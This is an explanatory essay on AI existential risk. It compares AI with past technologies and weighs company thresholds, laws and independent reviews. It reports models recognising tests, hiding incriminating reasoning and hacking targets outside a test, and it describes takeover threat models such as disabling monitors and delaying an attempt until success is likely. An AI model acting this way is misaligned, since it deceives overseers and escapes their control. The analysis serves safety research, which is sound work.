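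*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ten ways in which superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Some are political, such as the fear of nuclear war that leaders and voters share. The most important are about the technology. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than people, don't copy or improve themselves, and make no plans. Engineers can also calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it. The page does note one potential advantage of AI over reactors. People who fully understood AI could choose how a system thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor.

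Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that this list is itself an analogy, and that not all the differences make AI look worse. For example, nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, while the most capable AI systems developed from fairly harmless chat assistants.

### Why the first failure might be the last

Developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so nobody can tell in advance how it will behave in every new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce aims that resemble the intended ones but differ from them. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and led to people who love ice cream. Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, test a model and change course. That weakens the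 analogy, but these options help only if the tests reveal the model's aims.

With most technologies, engineers would discover such a mismatch, correct it and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people could solve alignment this way too, as they did flight, if they had enough attempts. But the method stops working once a system can kill everyone or resist correction, because the first serious failure after that point kills the people who would have learned from it. Developers can therefore test their techniques only before that point, even though the techniques have to work after it.

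*A Closer Look at Before and After*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses an imagined colleague called Bob to explain why tests run before an AI could take over might mislead. You could test whether Bob would be a safe dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town. But if the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the real job, his good behavior would reveal little about what he would do with an army. An AI system with no realistic chance of taking over is in a similar position. Testers could trick a system into thinking it had such a chance, but only if it was weak enough to be fooled, and a superintelligence might not be.

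Even a very successful theory can fail in new conditions. For two centuries, Newton's mechanics predicted nearly everything astronomers measured. One of the few anomalies was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century. Yet Newton's equations would be badly wrong for a spacecraft traveling to another star at close to the speed of light. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have no theory nearly as good as Newton's.

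Many proposed solutions would also have to work the first time. For example, a plan to detect a misaligned system early and switch it off would fail if the detector missed the system. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, is torn about this in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He feels that extra checks should make success more likely, but he wouldn't want to bet on them at such high stakes. His hesitation seems right because, although several independent checks would help, a system clever enough to look for a way past all of them would be a common cause of failure.

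### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless use three older fields as analogies, each for a single difficulty.

Space probes can have faults that engineers can't reach. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because its software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had tested the craft on Earth, where they could only approximate a real descent.

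Nuclear reactors operate within narrow margins. A chain reaction can grow faster than operators can respond, and operators can control it only because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1 per cent in uranium fuel, emerge after a delay. Adler notes that physicists know exactly when a chain reaction will start to run away, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI.

Computer security illustrates the problem of an intelligent opponent. Attackers search for a single unusual input that a program's developers never considered, so defences that work in ordinary use may be worthless against an attack. With a superintelligence, the attacker could be the system that the defences are meant to contain.

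These analogies are more careful than most, because each rests on a specific mechanism that could also operate in AI. But probes have landed on Mars, and most reactors run for decades without a serious accident. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute such successes to solid understanding of the engineering, which AI developers lack. The analogies therefore support a warning against building something powerful without understanding it, but they don't show that a superintelligence would try to kill everyone or would succeed.

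### Which differences have a precedent

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology hard to defend. Automated planning, learning from feedback and software copying all have long histories. The five most often cited differences vary considerably in how new they are.

**Strategic response.** Bacteria evolve in response to medicine. At one London hospital, Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14 per cent in 1946 to 59 per cent in 1948. But evolution has no foresight, so bacteria can't pretend to be harmless until doctors relax, as a person could. Kim Philby was a Soviet agent when British intelligence put him in charge of its anti-Soviet section in 1944, and he had earned that trust by acting like a loyal officer. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*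 points out that people have had thousands of years to learn how human intelligence goes wrong, and still haven't worked out how to get along.

A product that could deliberately deceive its makers would be a new kind of technology, but it would differ from human enemies only in degree, at least until it could outwit all its overseers. Developers also have advantages over spycatchers, because they can run a model thousands of times, erase its memory of each test and read some of its reasoning.

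AI's opacity differs from that of earlier technologies in degree. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They could still measure whether it relieved pain, because aspirin's chemistry doesn't change during a trial. Not knowing how a drug worked was sometimes disastrous, as when thalidomide, a sedative, caused malformations in more than 10,000 babies. Doctors were able to trace the harm to the drug, and governments to withdraw it, because the damage was visible and most people had never taken it.

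**Self-improvement.** American dairy cows gave more than four times as much milk in 2007 as in 1944, partly because farmers bred each generation from the best of the last. Machine tools are a closer precedent for AI that helps improve AI. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut accurate screws, and engineers used screws like these to make more accurate lathes. In both cases, people decided what to improve and judged the results. AI that does part of the work of improving AI differs from these cases only in degree. It would differ in kind if it also took over the deciding and judging.

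**Generality.** Bob Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general quoted by PC Gamer, says AI is "like electricity" and is "going to find its way into everything". Each use of electricity needs its own appliance, which engineers can test for that purpose. But one AI model can write software, advise a patient and negotiate a contract, so testers can't list everything it might do. Sienicki and Sienicki add that products built on the same model may share its weaknesses. Electricity grids have a similar problem. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people, so the difference is again one of degree, though a large one.

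**No second try.** A space programme can try again after losing a probe, though each probe may get only one chance. Many early missions were lost, mostly within minutes of launch, and engineers learned from the failures (Hackaday, 2019). The first six American Ranger probes to the Moon failed before the seventh sent back pictures in 1964. Even a single probe can sometimes be saved. Controllers reprogrammed the Galileo spacecraft when they discovered after launch that its main antenna had become stuck during a long stay in storage (Berman, *Sky Lights*, 2000).

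A failure that ended every programme at once would be different in kind from the failures of earlier technologies. This is true of any existential catastrophe, however, and it applies to AI only if AI could cause one. The closest precedent is the first atomic test in 1945. Before the test, physicists had to rely on calculation alone to rule out igniting the atmosphere. They were right, but nine years later their successors misjudged how the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb would react. AI developers have no theory that would let them attempt such a calculation.

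Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the differences matter most in combination. We can tolerate an opaque drug because it can't conceal its effects on purpose, and a deceitful employee because his colleagues are roughly as clever as he is. Neither is a precedent for a system that is opaque, deceptive and more capable than its overseers.

### Models that recognise tests

If models can detect tests, they could respond to them strategically. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and that its replies to researchers included "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

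Newer models recognise tests too. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the computer's responses. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of these runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found much higher rates for Astra in its own, more artificial scenarios, including 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as finding still more signs of awareness in Astra's successor.

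A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. When OpenAI left out the replayed tasks in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. That is reassuring, but a model may not write down that it has recognised a test. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

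Models can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test, which could lead them to do serious harm without any plan to deceive. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it appeared to have been given internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using the internet. It often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour. In some of this year's real security incidents, other companies' models wrongly took parts of their surroundings to be simulated.

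These results show that one condition for strategic deception is already partly met, but not that any current model is behaving well in order to gain power later.

### How much AI research AI now does

Each company measures self-improvement differently, so the figures need careful reading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The figure measures how long the agents ran, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as research output. Eight hours an agent spends on a failed experiment count the same as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

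OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its agents did very little high-level planning, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. In a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

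In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Google DeepMind has been more cautious. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini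 releases*. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the gains came very recently or he was using "recursive self-improvement" loosely.

AI can do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest continued at its old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes when little human work is left. Chip shortages could still slow it down. By this measure, AI's role in improving AI has gone well beyond the role machine tools played in improving machine tools, but people still set the direction.

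### Whether the claim can be proved wrong

Critics can object that treating AI as unique rules out the historical evidence that could correct that view. If someone says that every technology people learned to manage is too different from AI to be a guide, history cannot reassure them, but they could still cite any disaster as a warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their claims are about mechanisms, which researchers can study directly. For example, researchers can test whether models behave worse when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them, and whether a training method that works on one generation of models still works on the next. Good results would be evidence against the pessimists, but these tests can't cover the situation that worries them most, in which a system really could take over.

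The objection does count against extreme confidence. A lack of precedents makes the outcome harder to predict, but by itself gives no more reason to expect disaster than success. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Such a figure needs strong evidence about how AI systems form aims and what they could do, and that evidence doesn't exist. Adler is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, but thinks even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of killing everyone would be outlandish to tolerate.

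### One try or many

Kraus mainly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why a sharp boundary should separate systems that are safe to study from systems that could kill everyone. If each generation of AI differs only a little from the last, developers can keep correcting their methods and use each trusted system to help align the next.

However, gradual progress might not make failures visible. Suppose each generation of AI systems would have a 5 percentage point higher chance of succeeding at a takeover attempt than the one before. A misaligned system that tried at the first opportunity would probably fail, and developers could learn from the attempt. If misaligned systems waited until they had a 90 per cent chance, developers might have no failed attempt to learn from.

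More generations of systems also mean more chances of disaster. If each generation had a 2 per cent chance of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one in 30 generations would be about 45 per cent. But if developers learned enough from each generation to halve the risk in the next, the total chance would stay below 4 per cent. The case for gradual progress therefore depends on whether safety methods improve faster than the systems become dangerous.

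Using AI to align AI might speed up that learning. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that this plan applies untried methods to a problem of unknown difficulty, and that everyone dies if it fails. Even if the problem were easy, the methods would still be untried. Early steam engineers solved their problem, but boilers kept exploding for generations. Kraus replies that we can't rule out AI systems capable enough to make useful discoveries and still safe enough to work with. The two positions are compatible, since a plan can be worth pursuing but too unreliable to depend on.

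Kraus also criticises the book's account of how people would react. In its takeover story, a system called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, yet its developers do no real safety testing. Real developers did much more in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. In August it also restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. The computing power its researchers used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in a week, but increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop.

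## What makes a safety gap an existential vulnerability

OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top risk level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". A developer can learn from such a rating that a model needs stronger protection, but not whether humanity could recover if that protection failed.

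A safety gap becomes an existential vulnerability when no other safeguard would reliably prevent an existential catastrophe. Researchers have proposed several ways to test for this. Companies and governments have also set thresholds, but they designed most of them for much smaller disasters.

### Three stages on the way to extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages, each of which people have a chance to block. Prevention stops a disaster from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving the survivors unable to recover. A hazard has to get past all three, so the chance of extinction is

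*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that a disaster starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

With some invented figures, we can see how much the later stages matter:

| | Disaster starts (*c*) | It becomes global (*g*) | It ends in extinction (*e*) | Chance of extinction (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
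| All three defences work fairly well | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Prevention fails completely | 100% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| All three defences are five times weaker | 50% | 50% | 5% | 1 in 80 |

In the second row a disaster is certain, but extinction is still unlikely because the other two defences hold. Extinction is more than twelve times as likely in the third row, even though no defence has failed completely. A safety gap is therefore most dangerous when it weakens all three defences at once, as a common-cause failure does to the barriers in a reactor.

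*g* and *e* are easy to misread because they depend on how the hazard got past the earlier stages. Health officials have a reasonable chance of containing a natural virus that leaks from a laboratory, but a much worse chance if an attacker designed the virus to spread before anyone shows symptoms. An AI system that had deceived its testers would probably also be good at deceiving the people trying to respond, so we can't assume the response would work as well as it does in ordinary accidents.

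People can also use the formula to decide where to spend money. Halving any one of the three chances halves the risk of extinction, whether that chance falls from 10 per cent to 5 or from 1 per cent to 0.5. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise working on whichever chance people can halve the most times. For example, little could keep a large asteroid's effects local, so deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies makes more sense. The cheapest improvements at each stage eventually run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three stages.

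We can also measure some AI safeguards by how many times they halve the failure rate. In tests where people try to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, a little more than two halvings. This is a real improvement in prevention, but someone who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI watches riskier accounts more closely, which should make repeated attempts harder. Refusals also don't prevent a model from starting to hack without being asked.

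### How a hazard gets past each stage

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify hazards by how they would defeat each defence. Four of their examples show how different the routes can be:

| Scenario | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | A deliberate attack | It spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere they go |
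| An asteroid hits the Earth | A natural event | The effects are worldwide from the start | Dust blocks the sun and harvests fail |
| A false alarm sets off a nuclear war | An accident | A few people can launch whole arsenals | Harvests fail in a nuclear winter |
| An AI system improves rapidly and kills people who might interfere with it | Nobody foresaw the danger | One technical advance greatly increases its power | It deliberately seeks out survivors |

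The last entry in the table is the strongest reason to treat loss of control differently from other disasters. Submarine crews, isolated islanders and people with stored food might survive an asteroid or an epidemic, but an intelligent adversary could anticipate their plans and look for them. If such an adversary existed, a global catastrophe might be far more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear war is.

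The model covers only extinction, not other existential catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that permanent disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. We could adapt the formula by redefining *e* as the chance that the harm becomes permanent. Shelters and food stores would be useless against disempowerment, but it would help to keep the institutions and skills that people would need to reverse it.

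Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against using the same multiplication for every route, because misuse, accidents and competition between companies work differently. More generally, they advise finding separate evidence for each step. If an AI system helps criminals shut down a hospital, that is some evidence about how disasters start, but very little about whether one could spread worldwide or leave no survivors.

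An event that could not cause extinction itself can also raise the risk of it by weakening defences against something else. Cotton-Barratt's group illustrates this with the deadliest accident in aviation history. In 1977 a terrorist bomb closed the airport on Gran Canaria, and airliners diverted to Tenerife. So many were parked there that others had to taxi along the runway, and two jumbo jets collided, killing 583 people. The bomb had removed the usual precaution of keeping taxiing aircraft away from those taking off.

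### Which critical systems a failure can reach

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin et al., 2018) focuses on what a disaster would damage. It classifies each risk by the critical systems it affects, how its effects spread around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. It lists 45 critical natural, technological and social systems.

For a safety gap in AI, the list helps identify weaknesses that one failure would expose together. Suppose a flaw lets attackers shut down a payment network. Shops can accept cash while engineers restore the network. If the same flaw also affects electricity and telephones, the shops can't refrigerate food, and the engineers can't easily reach each other or power their equipment. The wider attack does more initial damage and makes that damage harder to repair, so both *c* and *g* rise.

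Like the typology of Liu, Lauta and Maas, this approach helps people find weak points but not estimate how likely a disaster is. Damage to many critical systems also does not show that nobody would survive. Showing that requires a separate argument, which RAND tried to construct.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a three-person RAND team tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They had thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they examined only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Of the three stages, they were mostly studying *e*.

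The team examined three existing threats that an AI system might exploit:

- **Nuclear war.** There are more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Even if AI launched all of them, the team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.
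- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.
- **Changing the climate.** Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, such as the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases exist, however, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year.

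The hypothesis therefore failed for two of the three threats. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be extremely hard to carry out. The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles.
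3. It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating after society had begun to collapse, because killing the last survivors would take further work.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Despite the title, the team analysed scenarios rather than playing a wargame. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development because people greatly value its benefits. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and watching for pandemics, which would all reduce the danger from both people and AI.

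The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a system that had taken control could take as long as it liked, and could have some people kill others, as governments have done in genocides with very simple weapons. This is a good reason not to take comfort from the difficulty of RAND's scenarios. If people had permanently lost control, the choice of weapon would hardly matter, and the loss would already be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died.

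But the reply assumes the most difficult step, which is taking control and keeping it. To do that, a system would need most of what RAND lists, including power over physical systems, human help or concealment, and the ability to manage without people who might turn on it. The list is therefore a useful test for either scenario. A safety gap that gives a system better hacking skills may help it gain power over physical systems, but it does little to help it manage without people while AI still depends on them to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres.

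RAND also considered only complete extinction, a stricter standard than existential catastrophe, so its finding about nuclear war does not rule out a permanent collapse of civilisation. It studied threats that already exist, but mirror bacteria, or a threat nobody has thought of, might leave fewer survivors.

### The thresholds that companies use

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

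OpenAI calls a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is a model that speeds up research so much that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The self-improvement threshold comes closest to the existential scenarios, since fast automated research could leave people too little time to respond.

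Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The company has revised the policy several times since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds added since the previous risk report for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, because early versions are often vague or test the wrong thing. But outsiders then have to check whether a model still counts as acceptable because it is safe or because the threshold changed.

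Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm if nobody took further precautions. The September 2025 version describes the harm as "severe scale" rather than giving a number of deaths. It also extends the framework to misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. That ability matters more to an existential assessment than a death count, because people need it to respond to almost anything else that goes wrong.

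### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet them. The code specifies four risks, which Chin lists as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers define their own levels of risk and explain which ones they consider acceptable, as the code does not set a threshold number of deaths. It tells them to consider how fast harm could develop, whether it could cascade, and whether it would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Of the documents compared here, the code comes closest to having developers consider the later stages of a disaster.

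California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, but not to keep the risks below a fixed level.

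New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul aligned the definition with California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

All these figures are tiny compared with an existential catastrophe. The last column below divides the world's population, about 8.2 billion, by the number of deaths in each threshold:

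| Threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage | How many times more people extinction would kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | About 160 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | About 160 million |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Up to 8 million |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Up to 8 million |
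| Google DeepMind's framework | No figure | No figure | – |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | – |
| Chin's "catastrophic risk" | Several million | No figure | A few thousand |
| Bostrom's "civilisational devastation" | About 1.2 billion | World GDP falls by more than half for over a decade | About 7 |

The gap is not in itself a fault in the laws. Governments want to know about an AI accident that could kill 50 people, and a duty that began only at a billion deaths would be useless for that purpose. But a model that crosses one of these thresholds may pose no danger to humanity as a whole. The Madrid train bombings of 2004, for example, killed more than 190 people but did not threaten humanity's survival.

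A death count can also miss the beginning of something much worse. A model that copied itself out of its developer's control might hurt nobody for a year. California's law partly covers this. If a model deceives its developer outside a test to get around the developer's controls, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it even if no one is injured.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) write on behalf of the lead sponsors of these laws in New York, Illinois and California. They call on AI companies to agree on limits to the pace of development and to let outsiders verify them. They say such coordinated efforts are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, which suggests they doubt that reporting rules and thresholds alone would be enough.

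### The December 2026 test of a "Critical" capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network so far. Earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but its designers planted none and gave it stronger defences.

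GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol on none. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that the institute expected it to last much longer. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Along the way, the models devised experiments to test their own guesses, and wrote or fixed the software they needed. According to AISI, no model had done any of this on its earlier networks.

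AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical in cybersecurity. The conditions favoured the models because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An attacker using the public version would face refusals and monitoring, and a real company might notice the intrusion and disconnect its machines.

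The test is strong evidence that attacks on well-defended companies have become easier to start. A price of $168 a time would deter very few attackers, so much now depends on who can use the model without its safeguards. The test provides much less evidence about *g*, because no defenders were there to respond, and it provides almost no evidence about *e*. Within days, people had repaired most of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed, and even a much longer failure would leave many survivors.

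On that basis, a gap in protection against misuse of Astra looks like a severe vulnerability but not an existential one. The case is more worrying if the model itself is the attacker, because developers also run their monitors, access controls and shutdown systems on computer networks. A misaligned model that could break into well-defended networks might disable these systems, so the same capability would weaken both prevention and response. The model would still need a way to survive without human help, which the test did not measure.

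### Grades for existential safety

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their plans for systems more dangerous than those they have now. A panel of outside experts grades each company in several areas, including "existential safety", which covers whether the company has a credible strategy for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a D in this area, although the best overall grade was a C+.

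A D is a judgement about a company's plans and research, so it doesn't measure how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe. A developer with weak models and no plan could deserve an F while posing little immediate danger. The institute also campaigns for stronger limits on AI, though the panel decides the grades. The grades are now a year old, and the companies have since faced the break-ins of 2026 and discussed slowing down.

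The grades are still useful because they distinguish doing better than competitors from doing enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise argues that the best of the alternatives can be "insufficient to meet the moment". Most company thresholds don't settle whether a developer is doing enough, since it can follow its own framework perfectly and still have no plan for a system that resists correction.

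### Working through Anthropic's low-risk claim

In its August report, which covers models up to 15 July, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low, one step higher than the "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that testers have missed. If a model did, Anthropic says only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Its argument therefore relies much more on the absence of such misalignment than on the ability to contain it.

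METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

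The review itself was limited because METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The veto is less likely to have softened the findings, given that Anthropic allowed such critical ones to be published.

The safety gap is the difference between the evidence and safeguards Anthropic has and those that would justify confidence. If METR is right, two of the three stages are uncertain: prevention, because a misaligned model might pass the tests, and response, because the monitors might miss what it does. Neither defence is clearly strong enough without the limits on what the models can do. METR's findings don't suggest that the July models could control the necessary physical systems or survive without people, both of which are on RAND's list, so the gap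 was probably not yet an existential vulnerability.

Limited capability is a good reason to consider a system safe. In one way it is the best kind of evidence, since a model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims are. But this evidence fails if testers underestimate what the model can do. Anthropic lists this risk among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

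The larger problem is that the protection from a model's limited capability is temporary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being severely misaligned and that safeguards have a 50 per cent chance of missing its attempt to cause a catastrophe. If the model is so limited that only 1 in 1,000 of the missed attempts would succeed, the overall chance of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. If a more capable later model would succeed 1 time in 5, the chance rises to 1 in 100. The risk has grown 200-fold, although the alignment methods and safeguards work as well as before.

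METR was most reassured by limited capability, a protection that Anthropic didn't build and that each more capable model reduces. The AISI results show how quickly such a limit can disappear. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but the next models to attempt it succeeded on every completed run. Before training its next model, a developer that relies on limited capability needs to know which safeguard will replace that limit.

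METR had access to much more of Anthropic's private data for a second review, published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk, this time from automated AI research, was low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. They also show that even people with access to a company's internal data may be unable to say for certain which side of a threshold a model is on.

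### What remains a matter of judgement

Assessors first have to decide how much to trust alignment tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop while outsiders have to rely on judgements they can't inspect, so companies should publish more of the evidence. This would let more people find mistakes, though it could also reveal weaknesses to attackers.

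Estimates of *g* and *e* depend even more on judgement, because no AI system has caused a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep AI systems from gaining much power, so they would expect the response to work in most cases. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to defeat both the response and any survivors, which would put *g* and *e* close to 1. The two sides could agree on the three-stage formula and on every test result for today's models, and still disagree about whether a gap was existential.

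People also have to decide what success rate counts as "reliably". A backup that works nine times in ten would be excellent for a hospital's computers, but if it were the last defence against extinction, humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of dying out each time the other defences failed. No test can settle how much of that risk to accept, because the answer depends partly on how much weight people give to future generations and to the benefits of AI.

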